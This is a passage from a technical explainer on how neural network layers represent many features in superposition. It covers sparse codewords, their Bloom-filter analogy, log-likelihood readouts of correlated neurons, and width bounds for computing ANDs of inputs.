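### Sparse codewords

The usual repair is to let only a few neurons fire for each feature. If each codeword uses 5 neurons out of 50, the number of codewords is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,118,760

This number is far smaller than 2⁵⁰ but far larger than 50. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, study such codes as part of a theory of the neocortex. They consider the loss of patterns meaningless in practice, because 2,048 neurons with 40 active still allow about 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ codewords.

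However, a layer can't assign all two million sets to features. If it did, and two features with no neurons in common were present, ten neurons would fire. Those ten contain 252 sets of five, so 250 absent features would look as present as the two real ones.

Usable codewords therefore have to overlap little. If no two codewords share more than one neuron, no pair of neurons appears in more than one codeword. Each codeword contains 10 pairs and 50 neurons form 1,225 pairs, so at most 122 codewords fit. In exchange, the code comes with a guarantee. Any four present features can account for at most four of the five neurons of an absent one, so at least one of its neurons stays silent. The same argument with triples and quadruples gives the other limits:

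| Most neurons that two codewords share | Codewords, at most | Features that can be present with no risk of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | all 10 |
| 1 | 122 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,960 | 2 |
| 3 | 46,060 | 1 |
| 4 | 2,118,760 | 1 |

The first row is a local code with five neurons per feature. From the second row on, there can be more features than neurons, but the number of features that can safely be present together falls to four, then two, then one.

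### How often present features cover an absent one

Guaranteeing a correct readout for every possible combination of features takes many neurons, and a network may do well enough with readouts that are usually right. To see how often they fail, suppose the codewords are random.

When several features are present, the readout has to change first. The matching score for a single feature subtracts the activity of neurons that should be silent, but some of those neurons fire for the other features, so the score would reject features that are present. The readout should instead check only whether every neuron in a feature's codeword fires. It then detects every feature that is present, but it also falsely detects an absent feature when the codewords of the present features together include every neuron in the absent feature's codeword.

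Let there be n neurons, k neurons in each codeword and s present features. We can work out the chance of a false alarm in four steps:

- A given neuron is outside one random codeword with probability 1 − k/n.
- It is outside all s codewords, and therefore silent, with probability (1 − k/n)ˢ.
- It fires with probability 1 − (1 − k/n)ˢ.
- All k neurons of the absent feature fire with probability of about (1 − (1 − k/n)ˢ)ᵏ.

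Ahmad and Hawkins derive the same formula. With n = 50 and k = 5, it gives the values in the third column below. The last column is the exact chance multiplied by the number of absent features in a layer of 1,000 features.

| Features present | Neurons firing, on average | Chance of a false alarm, formula | Exact chance | False alarms among 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.00025 | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
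| 5 | 41% | 0.012 | 0.009 | 9 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 110 |

The formula slightly overestimates the chance that all of an absent feature's neurons are covered, because its last step treats the neurons as independent. Each codeword contains exactly five neurons, so a codeword that covers one of the absent feature's neurons has only four left to cover the others.

With five features present, an error rate of 0.9% per feature applies to nearly a thousand absent features, so the readouts flag about fourteen features as present, most of them wrongly. With two present, there is a false alarm on roughly one input in eleven. This small layer is therefore usable only when no more than about two or three of its 1,000 features are present.

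Larger layers produce far fewer false alarms. Ahmad and Hawkins give the example of 1,024 neurons with 20 in each codeword. When 20 codewords are active, the chance of a false alarm for any one absent feature is about 1 in 5.5 billion, so even a million features would almost never produce one. With only two neurons per codeword, the chance would be about 1 in 680. Longer codewords are harder to cover, but they also make more neurons fire, so an intermediate length works best. With 50 neurons and five features present, the formula gives a false-alarm probability of 0.034 for codewords of two neurons, 0.012 for five, 0.011 for six and 0.019 for ten.

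The estimate also assumes that codewords are independent of each other and of which features occur together. Foldiak and Endres point out that with random codewords, similar items don't get similar codes, so what a network learns about one item doesn't carry over to similar ones. If a network instead gives related features overlapping codewords, and those features also tend to occur together, false alarms among them will be more common than the formula predicts.

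### The same arithmetic in computer science

Programmers have used this scheme, called a Bloom filter, since 1970. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves. As *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters* (2019) explains, every bit starts at 0. To add an item, the program uses fixed "hash" functions to compute k effectively random positions from it, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check whether an item is in the set, the program looks at the bits at that item's k positions. If any of them is 0, the item was never added, but if they are all 1, it probably was.

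In a layer of neurons, the bits are the neurons, the positions are a feature's codeword, and the set is the features present. The formula is also almost the same. *Bloom Filter Encoding for Machine Learning* (2025) gives the Bloom filter version, in the letters used above, as (1 − e^(−ks/n))ᵏ. The two differ slightly because a hash function can pick the same position twice, whereas a codeword here always has exactly k different neurons. The resemblance may go beyond the mathematics, since *neural networks learn bloom filters* reports a trained network whose hidden layer works this way.

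Setting a bit to 1 a second time has no effect, but a neuron's activations can add up. A neuron with an activation of 2 can then make up for one with an activation of 0, as in the athlete network. A single sum with a cut-off therefore reproduces the Bloom filter's test only if no activation can exceed 1.

### How many bits each neuron carries

An on-off neuron can carry at most one bit. To find how much of that a code uses, take the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely inputs it distinguishes and divide by the number of neurons:

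| Code | Neurons | What the code identifies | Bits per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary number | 50 | one of 2⁵⁰ items | 1 |
| Local code | 50 | one of 50 items | 0.11 |
| Sparse, every codeword in use | 50 | one of 2,118,760 items | 0.42 |
| Sparse, random codewords | 50 | two of 1,000 features | 0.38 |
| Sparse, random codewords | 1,024 | 20 of 1,000,000 features | 0.33 |

The last two rows allow for rare false alarms. Sparse codes therefore carry less than half as much information as a binary number could, but they can represent several features at once.

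How much information a layer can carry also depends on the decoder, the procedure that reads it. A Bloom filter checks each item without using the results for the others. According to *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters*, this requires about 1.44 times the theoretical minimum space, so each stored bit carries at most about 0.69 bits of information. That explains the trouble with five features present, since identifying five out of 1,000 features takes about 43 bits, and 50 neurons read this way supply at most about 35.

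A more powerful decoder could look for the smallest set of features that explains the whole pattern of activations. Shi and colleagues compare decoders by how wide a layer each one needs. For this kind of search, a width proportional to s log(F/s) is enough, where F is the total number of features and s is the number present. The information needed to say which features are present grows at about the same rate, so the bits per neuron needn't fall as more features are present. For a single linear map with no cut-off, the required width grows almost as fast as s², so doubling the number of features present takes nearly four times the width but provides only about twice the information. This result assumes a strict standard, under which the map has to be accurate for every combination of s features with values between −1 and 1, and average accuracy could be better.

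The readouts in a pattern code fall between these two decoders because they apply a cut-off after a weighted sum. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses a decoder that takes one weighted sum per feature, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. If the feature directions are spread evenly and overlap little, this decoder finds the right features with high probability even when the number present is on the order of d/log F, where d is the number of dimensions. So for random combinations of features, one cut-off per feature can come within a constant factor of the elaborate search, provided there are far more features in total than are present. The paper gives a separate exact criterion for worst-case combinations.

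These theorems concern layers whose values can be any real number. With unlimited precision, a single neuron could carry any amount of information in the digits of its activation. Shi and colleagues point out that the number of dimensions therefore sets no limit on the information unless the precision is also specified. If values run from −R to R and later layers can only distinguish values at least δ apart, each dimension carries at most log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. For example, a range from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5 gives five levels, or about 2.3 bits.

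## How unreliable neurons give a reliable answer together

Each neuron in the athlete network always fired when both names came from its group, and only then. Neurons in a trained language model are less reliable. One might fire for "social security" in most sentences that contain the phrase, but also in many that don't. A group of such neurons can still be right almost every time, as long as they make their errors on different inputs.

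### What "noise" means in a language model

*A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* gives two reasons why a single brain cell's response is weak evidence about what an animal sees. The cell responds to several properties of a stimulus, so very different stimuli can produce identical responses. Its response to the same stimulus can also vary from one occasion to the next.

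Only the first reason carries over to language models. A model's forward pass, the computation that turns a text into probabilities for the next token, is deterministic. Chatbots still often give different answers to the same question, but mainly because the software picks each token at random according to those probabilities. Some differences remain even without random picking. The AI company Thinking Machines traces them to rounding in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, and servers change that order according to how many requests they are processing at once.

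The noise in a language model's neuron is therefore mostly its response to other features. Hänni and colleagues write the input to a shared neuron as the AND that it helps to compute plus "interference terms". For "social security" this is

(social + security − 1) + (number of other words from the neuron's set that are present)

If "social" and one other word from the set are present, the neuron fires even though the phrase is absent. The input weights in this construction are all 0 or 1, so other words can only raise the activation. A trained network can also have negative weights, which can let another feature keep the neuron from firing when the phrase is present. The activation strength can also vary with context.

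If a neuron fires on 80% of inputs with a feature, the 80% is a share of texts. On any one text, the neuron either fires every time the model runs or never fires.

### Six neurons, then twelve

Suppose each neuron in a group fires on 80% of the inputs that contain a feature and on 10% of those that don't. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one neuron's error on an input doesn't change the chance that another neuron errs on it.

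With six neurons, let the readout report the feature when at least four fire. The chance that exactly j neurons fire is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of six, times the chance that those j fire and the others stay silent. When the feature is present, the chance of a correct detection, or hit, is

15 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ = 0.246 + 0.393 + 0.262 = 0.901

When it is absent, the chance of a false alarm is

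15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ = 0.00127

With twelve neurons and a cut-off of eight, the same sums have five terms. The chance of a hit is

495 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2⁴ + 220 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2³ + 66 × 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2² + 12 × 0.8¹¹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹² = 0.927

Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.9 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.0000034.

Now let the feature be rare, present in one input out of 10,000. A million inputs then contain it 100 times:

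| Readout | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 80% | 10% | 80 | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| 4 of 6 | 90% | 0.13% | 90 | 1,270 | 6.6% |
| 8 of 12 | 93% | 0.00034% | 93 | 3 | 96% |

The extra neurons barely change the hit rate but reduce false alarms, which matter more because nearly all inputs lack the feature. The six-neuron readout has a 90% hit rate and a 0.13% false-alarm rate, yet 93% of its detections are wrong. If half the inputs contained the feature, 99.9% of its detections would be correct, so a readout's performance on a balanced test set is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary text.

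### How much weight each neuron deserves

Counting works here because the neurons are equally reliable. When they aren't, we can work with odds, the probability that the feature is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In this example, a neuron that fires multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8. A silent neuron multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or divides them by 4.5. If the errors are independent, we can multiply the factors for all the neurons together.

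Before looking at any neuron, the odds that the feature is present are 1 to 9,999. If eight of twelve neurons fire, the odds are multiplied by 8⁸/4.5⁴, or about 40,900, which makes them about 4 to 1 in favour. If only seven fire, the odds are about 9 to 1 against. Eight is therefore the lowest cut-off at which the feature is more likely present than absent. With a group of only six neurons, the odds are still slightly against the feature when five fire, so all six have to fire, which happens on only 26% of the inputs that contain the feature.

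Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If neuron i fires on a share pᵢ of inputs with the feature and qᵢ of those without it, then it contributes

log(pᵢ/qᵢ) if it fires, and log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)) if it is silent

This quantity is the neuron's log-likelihood ratio. Under independence, comparing the total with a threshold is the best possible rule, in the sense that no other rule based on the same on-off responses has more hits without also having more false alarms. The total is also equal to a constant plus Σwᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 otherwise, and

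wᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + log((1 − qᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ))

So the best readout is again a weighted sum with a cut-off, and a network needs nothing extra to account for silent neurons. Engineers use the same rule to combine yes-or-no reports from several sensors, and *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* credits it to Chair and Varshney.

Neurons can be useful in quite different ways:

| Neuron | Fires with the feature | Fires without it | Effect on the odds if it fires | Effect on the odds if it is silent |
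|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | × 8 | ÷ 4.5 |
| Specific | 30% | 0.1% | × 300 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Broad | 99% | 50% | × 2 | ÷ 50 |

The broad neuron fires on half of all other text, so its firing is almost no evidence that the feature is present, but when it doesn't fire, the feature is almost ruled out. A researcher who studied only the inputs that activate this neuron most strongly would probably miss its role in the code.

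Neuroscientists use a similar sum to infer a stimulus from the activity of a group of brain cells. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* gives a formula for the log-likelihood of a stimulus, which multiplies each cell's actual spike count by the logarithm of its expected count, adds up the results, and subtracts the expected counts. Because of the subtraction, a silent cell lowers the likelihood of any stimulus that should have made it fire. This formula, too, assumes that the cells vary independently.

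### Averaging graded activations

A readout can also average the activations themselves, without first reducing them to on or off. Suppose the feature raises each neuron's activation by d on average, and other features make it fluctuate with a standard deviation of s. Averaging k neurons leaves the difference d unchanged, while independent fluctuations partly cancel and shrink to s/√k. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

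(d/s) × √k

Doubling this ratio takes four times as many neurons, yet in the detection example, twice as many neurons reduced the false alarms by a factor of about 370. Error rates fall much faster than the signal-to-noise ratio rises because large deviations are so rare in a bell curve. If d is twice s, the fluctuations follow a bell curve and the cut-off lies midway, then one neuron gives a false alarm on 16% of inputs without the feature, four neurons on 2.3%, nine on 0.13% and sixteen on 0.003%.

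Averaging lets an unusually strong activation in one neuron make up for others that stay inactive, which is the drawback already seen in the athlete network.

### When neurons err together

All of these figures depend on independence. Suppose instead that every pair of neurons has correlation r. The variance of the sum of k activations then has k terms of s² from the individual neurons and k(k − 1) terms of rs² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

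s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

As k grows, this approaches rs² and never falls below it. Averaging removes the part of the noise that differs between neurons and keeps the part they share. The table shows how many independent neurons would give the same variance:

| Neurons | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.12 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 12 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
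| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 8.3 | 2.0 |

Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) measured the correlation used in the 0.12 column in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*. They wanted to explain why single brain cells often detect subtle changes in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer does, even though the observer has many cells to draw on. They recorded pairs of cells while repeating the same stimulus and found an average correlation of 0.12. Although this correlation is weak, the formula above implies that averaging a pool of any size is no more reliable than averaging about eight independent cells.

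*Neural population coding* distinguishes noise correlation, which is how two cells vary together when the stimulus stays the same, from signal correlation, which is how similar their average responses are across different stimuli. Noise correlation has no counterpart in a deterministic language model, because repeating an input produces the same activations. In a language model, the correlation that limits a readout is the one across different inputs, calculated separately for inputs that contain the feature and inputs that don't.

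Such correlations are likely because related phrases share words. "Social services" and "national security" each contain one word of "social security", so they can activate some of the same neurons. Suppose that 1% of the inputs without the feature contain a related phrase, and that each of the twelve neurons fires on half of those. On the rest, each fires 9.6% of the time. Each neuron's overall rate is still 10%, so examining the neurons one at a time would not reveal the change, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.018.

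At least eight of the twelve neurons now fire together on 19% of the related phrases, which raises the overall false-alarm rate to 0.19%, nearly 570 times what it was. The share of detections that are correct drops from 96% to under 5%. Adding neurons also helps much less, since going from six to twelve only reduces false alarms from 0.45% to 0.19%. When eight neurons fire, the log-likelihood sum still gives a probability of 80% that the feature is present, but the true figure is about 1%.

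This is hard to see from the variance formula, because a correlation of 0.018 raises the variance of a twelve-neuron average by only 20%. False alarms depend on the rare inputs where many neurons err at once, and we can learn little about those from an average over pairs. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated errors, but the extended rule requires the correlations among pairs, triples and all larger groups. Twelve neurons have 4,083 such correlations for inputs with the feature and another 4,083 for inputs without it.

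### Neurons that share different things

The neurons for one feature are less likely to err on the same input if they differ in what else they respond to. Hänni and colleagues arrange this by choosing at random which words each neuron reads. Suppose each neuron has a 10% chance of reading any given word. In the group of neurons that read both "social" and "security", about one in ten also reads "services". On the input "social services", only those neurons in the group fire, so the group's average activation is about 0.1. If all the neurons in the group instead read the same three words, all of them would fire, and the average would be 1 no matter how many neurons there were.

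Their proof also shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons in the layer when neither word of a pair is present. When one of the two words is present, the error is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. Near misses such as "social services" therefore limit accuracy in a wide layer.

However, the random choice happens only once. With twelve neurons for "social security", the chance that eight or more also read "services" is about 3 in a million, by the same binomial sum as before. If that happens, the readout is wrong on "social services" every time. Further training could change the weights, but repeating the input can't help, although it might in a brain.

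Different selectivity also allows a better readout than the average. Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, point out that the floor of rs² applies to averaging and not to every way of reading a population. If the readout adds half of the neurons and subtracts the other half, the shared fluctuation cancels, and after dividing by k the variance is

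s²(1 − r)/k

The error left after subtraction keeps shrinking toward zero as neurons are added, and it is smaller when the correlation is higher. Subtraction would also cancel the signal if all the neurons responded to it equally, so the method needs neurons that respond differently. For uniformly correlated noise, Abbott and Dayan show that the information available to the best readout keeps growing with the number of neurons unless they all depend on the stimulus in the same way.

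In a language model, a neuron that responds to "services" but not to "security" could have a negative weight in the readout for "social security", as neuron 3 did in the "blood pressure" example at the start. When features outnumber neurons, such weights can cancel the most frequent or harmful kinds of interference, but not all of it.

Researchers still dispute whether shared noise sets a floor on error in real brains. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* extrapolated from hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of mice and predicted that tens of thousands, far fewer than the area contains, would hold 95% of the information about a stimulus's direction. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, instead found that the largest shared fluctuations overlapped too little with the difference between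 the stimuli to cap the information. They used recordings of roughly 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in each of five mice, which viewed stripes at angles between 43° and 47°. In one mouse, information grew roughly with the square root of the number of neurons, whereas it would have grown in direct proportion if the neurons had been independent. Both studies extrapolate beyond the recorded cells, and both find that correlated noise makes the cells partly redundant.

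### Correlation and redundancy in language models

The published correlations between neurons in language models don't settle how independent the neurons' errors are. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compared neurons selective for semantic roles, such as who performs an action and who undergoes it. Neurons for the same role were only slightly more correlated than neurons for different roles, though the gap widened in deeper layers. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) studied neurons associated with rare tokens and measured how many independent dimensions their activity occupies, relative to the number of neurons. In three Pythia models the ratio was 0.72 to 0.79, compared with 0.88 or 0.89 for randomly chosen neurons, so the rare-token neurons tend to act together.

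Neurons that detect the same feature should be correlated even if their errors are independent. On a test set where half the inputs contain the feature, any two neurons from the detection example would have a correlation of 0.49. To isolate the errors, researchers would have to measure the correlation separately for inputs with the feature and inputs without it.

Switching neurons off is a more direct way to test whether they can substitute for one another. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, in six different layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all other MLP neurons in those layers and then tried all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's predicted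 probabilities stay the same and rises as they change:

| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest (layer 14) and one in layer 5 | 0.65 |
| Those two and one in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", though the votes are unequal. The strongest neuron alone lowers the divergence to 0.68, yet the other five can replace it almost perfectly. This shows that the group can tolerate losing a neuron, but not that the neurons' errors are independent. The six lie at different depths, from layer 2 to layer 14, so a later neuron may be responding partly to the output of an earlier one. The prompts were also ones on which the group had already passed tests of its importance. Other groups lack this tolerance. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing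 a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

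## How many features a layer can compute this way

The athlete network can recognise 1,024 valid names with 20 neurons, because doubling the number of names adds only two neurons. In general, however, the number of features a layer can compute does not grow exponentially with its number of neurons. The number of neurons needed depends on what later layers have to read from the layer, and for most tasks it grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of features.

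### Which facts the athlete code can express

A later layer can read some, but not all, facts about a person from the athlete network's six neurons. For example, it can identify who plays basketball by adding the activations of neurons 4 and 5 and applying a cut-off of 1.5. This gives the right answer for all eight athletes because both neurons fire only for Tim Duncan and Michael Jordan.

A weighted sum of these neurons can't pick out the feature "plays tennis". Serena Williams has the codeword 110001 and Roger Federer has 011100, which add position by position to 121101. The codewords of Babe Ruth (111000) and Usain Bolt (010101) have the same total. Any weighted sum therefore gives both pairs the same combined score, so a readout that accepts both tennis players must also accept Ruth or Bolt. This is the same problem that the swapped surnames caused at the neurons' input, now occurring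 at their output.

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight athletes yes or no. For valid names, neurons 4 to 6 only repeat neurons 1 to 3 with 0 and 1 swapped, so a readout is a weighted sum of three bits with a cut-off. Such a sum can produce only 104 of the 256 labellings. Renumbering the athletes could make "plays tennis" readable, but some other fact would become unreadable.

Thomas Cover published a general count in 1965. Take N points in D dimensions, in general position (in three dimensions, this means that no four points lie in one plane). A weighted sum with a cut-off can produce

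2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For eight points in three dimensions, this is 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128, exactly half of all labellings. The athlete code has fewer because its eight points are the corners of a cube, and several sets of four corners lie in one plane.

A linear readout can always produce half of the possible labellings of N points when N is twice the number of adjustable values, counting the D weights and the cut-off. In high dimensions, this share drops steeply as N passes that value. With 99 weights and a cut-off, a readout can produce over 99.99% of the labellings of 150 points, half of those of 200 points and fewer than 0.1% of those of 250. A linear readout can therefore store about two arbitrary labels per dimension.

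An arbitrary yes-or-no fact about 1,024 people, such as who plays tennis, follows no simple rule, so reading it out takes about 512 dimensions. The 20-neuron code has only ten independent dimensions. Checking names needs a number of neurons that grows only logarithmically with the number of people, because valid names follow one simple rule, that every bit must agree.

### The AND of every pair

Hänni and colleagues study a task they call Universal AND. A layer receives m yes-or-no inputs, at most s of which are on at once. For each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, a linear readout of the layer must give the pair's AND to within an error ε on every allowed combination of inputs.

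Their layer works as follows:

1. Each neuron reads a random group of inputs, all with weight 1.
2. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs from its group are present.
3. The readout for a pair is the average activation of all neurons whose groups contain both inputs.

A small case with ten inputs, A to J, shows why the average works. Suppose four neurons read both A and B, and their groups are ABCD, ABEF, ABGH and ABIJ. The readout for "A and B" averages these four:

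| Present | ABCD | ABEF | ABGH | ABIJ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C, E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All four neurons fire when A and B are both present, but only the neuron that also reads C fires when A occurs with C instead. With up to four inputs present, the average output of a pair's four neurons is at least 1 if both inputs in the pair are present and at most 0.75 otherwise, so a cut-off between these values always distinguishes the two cases.

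The other pairs can each have four neurons of the same kind. A known arrangement puts the ten inputs into 30 overlapping groups of four so that any three inputs occur together in exactly one group. Each pair then occurs in four groups. With one neuron per group, 30 neurons make the ANDs of all 45 pairs readable, which is computational superposition in the strict sense.

For larger numbers of inputs, random groups work well and need far fewer neurons than one per AND. Suppose each neuron has a 20% chance of reading any given word, and at most two words are present. The readout for a pair can go wrong when one of its words occurs with some third word and at least half of the pair's neurons also read that third word. With n neurons, the chance of this for any particular pair and third word is at most (1 − 0.008)ⁿ. With 1,000 words, there are about 500 million combinations of a pair and a third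 word, and 3,100 neurons bring the chance that any of them fails below 1%. So 3,100 neurons can make all 499,500 ANDs readable with a cut-off of one half. For a million words, about 5,700 neurons are enough for 500 billion ANDs.

These neuron counts leave out the 5.7 billion input weights in the layer for a million words and the separate readout that each of the 500 billion ANDs needs. The calculation also assumes that at most two words are present at once. If five words were present, including only one from the pair, the other four would add about 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 to the readout on average. Smaller groups reduce this interference, but then fewer neurons take input from both words of a pair, so the layer has to be wider.

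The general theorem balances these two effects by giving each neuron a chance of log²(m)/√n of reading any given input. About log⁴(m) neurons then read both inputs in each pair, and a width on the order of log⁸(m)/ε² is enough for any fixed number of inputs present. The theorem describes growth for very large m, so it is a poor guide to actual sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸(m) is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. With an error ε of 0.25, the formula gives about 400 billion neurons, nearly one per pair.

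The method also works for ANDs of more than two inputs. For example, a bias of −2 makes a neuron fire only when at least three of its inputs are present. Other yes-or-no functions are combinations of ANDs. For instance, "exactly one of x and y" equals x + y − 2(x AND y). Hänni and colleagues use this to compute any small logical circuit in a single layer, but the number of inputs per AND can double with each step of the circuit, so the layer's width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

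### Random weights are enough

A layer can make every AND readable even if nobody designed or trained it. In another theorem, Hänni and colleagues draw each input weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero and set every bias to zero. To read "A and B", they divide the neurons into those whose weights for A and B have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. The readout adds the outputs of the first group and subtracts those of the second.

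With no other inputs present, the average activations in the two groups, as multiples of the weights' standard deviation, are:

| Present | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

If only A is present, B's weight has no effect, so the groups cancel. If both are present, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives a readout of 1 for a true pair. The remaining error comes from random sampling and shrinks as 1/√n, so the required width again grows roughly as 1/ε².

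Other inputs change the size of this difference, because the ReLU then acts on a larger and noisier sum. The detailed proof, which also covers superposed inputs, therefore assumes that all input vectors have about the same length. Adding two layers can make this assumption unnecessary.

Hänni and colleagues take the result as a sign that real networks may well use such codes, since training starts from random weights. The result also means that a researcher could find a readout for "social AND security" in a layer that never learned the phrase.

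### When the inputs are superposed too

So far, each input has had its own entry in the vector the layer reads. In a language model, the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, so the layer receives them in superposition. Hänni and colleagues therefore build an estimate of each input into the neurons' weights. For example, a neuron that should read "social" has weights that point along the direction representing "social".

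The estimates are imperfect because the directions overlap. In a space of n dimensions, random directions overlap by about 1/√n, so each estimate has an error of roughly that size for every feature present. A neuron in the general construction reads about m/√n inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it collects an error from each. Since the errors have random signs, the total grows only with the square root of their number:

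√(m/√n) × 1/√n = √m / n^(3/4)

This stays below 1 as long as n is larger than m^(2/3). For a million inputs, that means more than 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The paper's summary gives this width, m^(2/3), for Universal AND with superposed inputs. The single-layer theorem gives a width that grows only as √m/ε², and m^(2/3) appears later as the width for circuits with many layers. With the random weights of the previous section, the paper allows m to be any fixed power of n, so the number of ANDs in this one task is not limited to any particular power of the number of neurons.

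### Why most tasks need more neurons

A layer that must be able to compute whichever ANDs are useful can compute only a limited number of them. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues compare with the widths above, found this limit by counting tasks. An architecture that can carry out any of T different tasks needs different weight values for each one. Specifying one of T tasks takes log₂(T) bits, so the weights must hold at least that many.

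Suppose a network must output 1,000 particular ANDs in any order a user chooses. There are 1,000! possible orders, so the weights must store at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,530. For F outputs, this minimum grows in proportion to F log F.

A layer with n inputs and n neurons has n² weights, so a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of n² bits. Specifying an arbitrary order for F features takes on the order of F log F bits, so n must be at least on the order of √(F log F). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For example, a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 8 bits per weight holds 8 million bits, so it can put at most about 460,000 ANDs in an arbitrary order.

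Allowing errors barely changes the result. Suppose the network may be wrong on 10% of the test inputs. Adler and Shavit consider only a collection of orders in which any two differ on more than 20% of those inputs. A network with 10% errors is still closer to its own task than to any other in the collection, so we can tell from its answers which task its weights specify. For 1,000 outputs, such a collection can contain 800! orders, and specifying one of them takes about 6,570 bits. The test has one input for each AND, with only that pair present. If it used every possible pair, a network that always answered "no" would usually be right.

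The order of the outputs may seem an artificial thing to count. But a network must also be able to select the right pairs, and that takes bits even if the order is irrelevant. With 1,000 words:

| What the network must be able to compute | Number of tasks | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 499,500 pairs, order irrelevant | 1 | 0 |
| Any 1,000 of the pairs, order irrelevant | C(499,500, 1,000) | about 10,400 |
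| Any half of the pairs, order irrelevant | C(499,500, 249,750) | about 499,500 |
| 1,000 fixed pairs, in any order | 1,000! | about 8,530 |

The first row is Universal AND, which computes the AND of every pair of features. It involves no choice of pairs, so the counting argument sets no minimum and is consistent with the tiny widths in the previous sections. A language model, however, has to learn that "social security" is a phrase and "social blood" is not, and its weights have to record that choice.

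The argument also does not limit any single function. Shi and colleagues stress that it concerns what an architecture can be set to do, and that a specialised function may have a much smaller implementation. A trained model could compute more than n²/log n features if they followed a regular pattern, as the ANDs of all pairs do.

### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also give a network that computes any chosen set of F ANDs with a width on the order of √F × log F. This is only a factor of √(log F) above their lower bound, or about 4.5 for a million outputs if we ignore constants.

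Their design gives each output, an AND of two inputs, its own random codeword of roughly log F neurons. Both inputs connect to all of those neurons with weight 1. The neurons have a bias of −1, so the codeword fires when both inputs are present but not when only one is. The network reads the AND by averaging over the codeword. In Universal AND, by contrast, each input has its own group of neurons, and a pair uses the neurons its two groups share.

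Assigning codewords to outputs works well when each input occurs in few ANDs. An input that occurs in thousands of ANDs would push the neurons of thousands of codewords toward firing, and a second such input would make many of those neurons fire by accident. Adler and Shavit therefore call an input "heavy" if it feeds more than F^(1/4) outputs, about 32 when F is a million. For ANDs of two heavy inputs, they assign groups of neurons to the inputs instead of the outputs. For ANDs with only one heavy input, they use a third method.

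The inputs and outputs are both in superposition, so mathematically the network first expands its input into m estimates and later compresses F results. It never has to store these long lists, because multiplying the matrices of consecutive linear steps in advance gives a single n × n matrix.

After the multiplication, each neuron should receive 0 or 1 but receives a slightly wrong value. Adler and Shavit choose n large enough to keep this noise below 1/4, and then a few layers with suitable biases remove it. For example,

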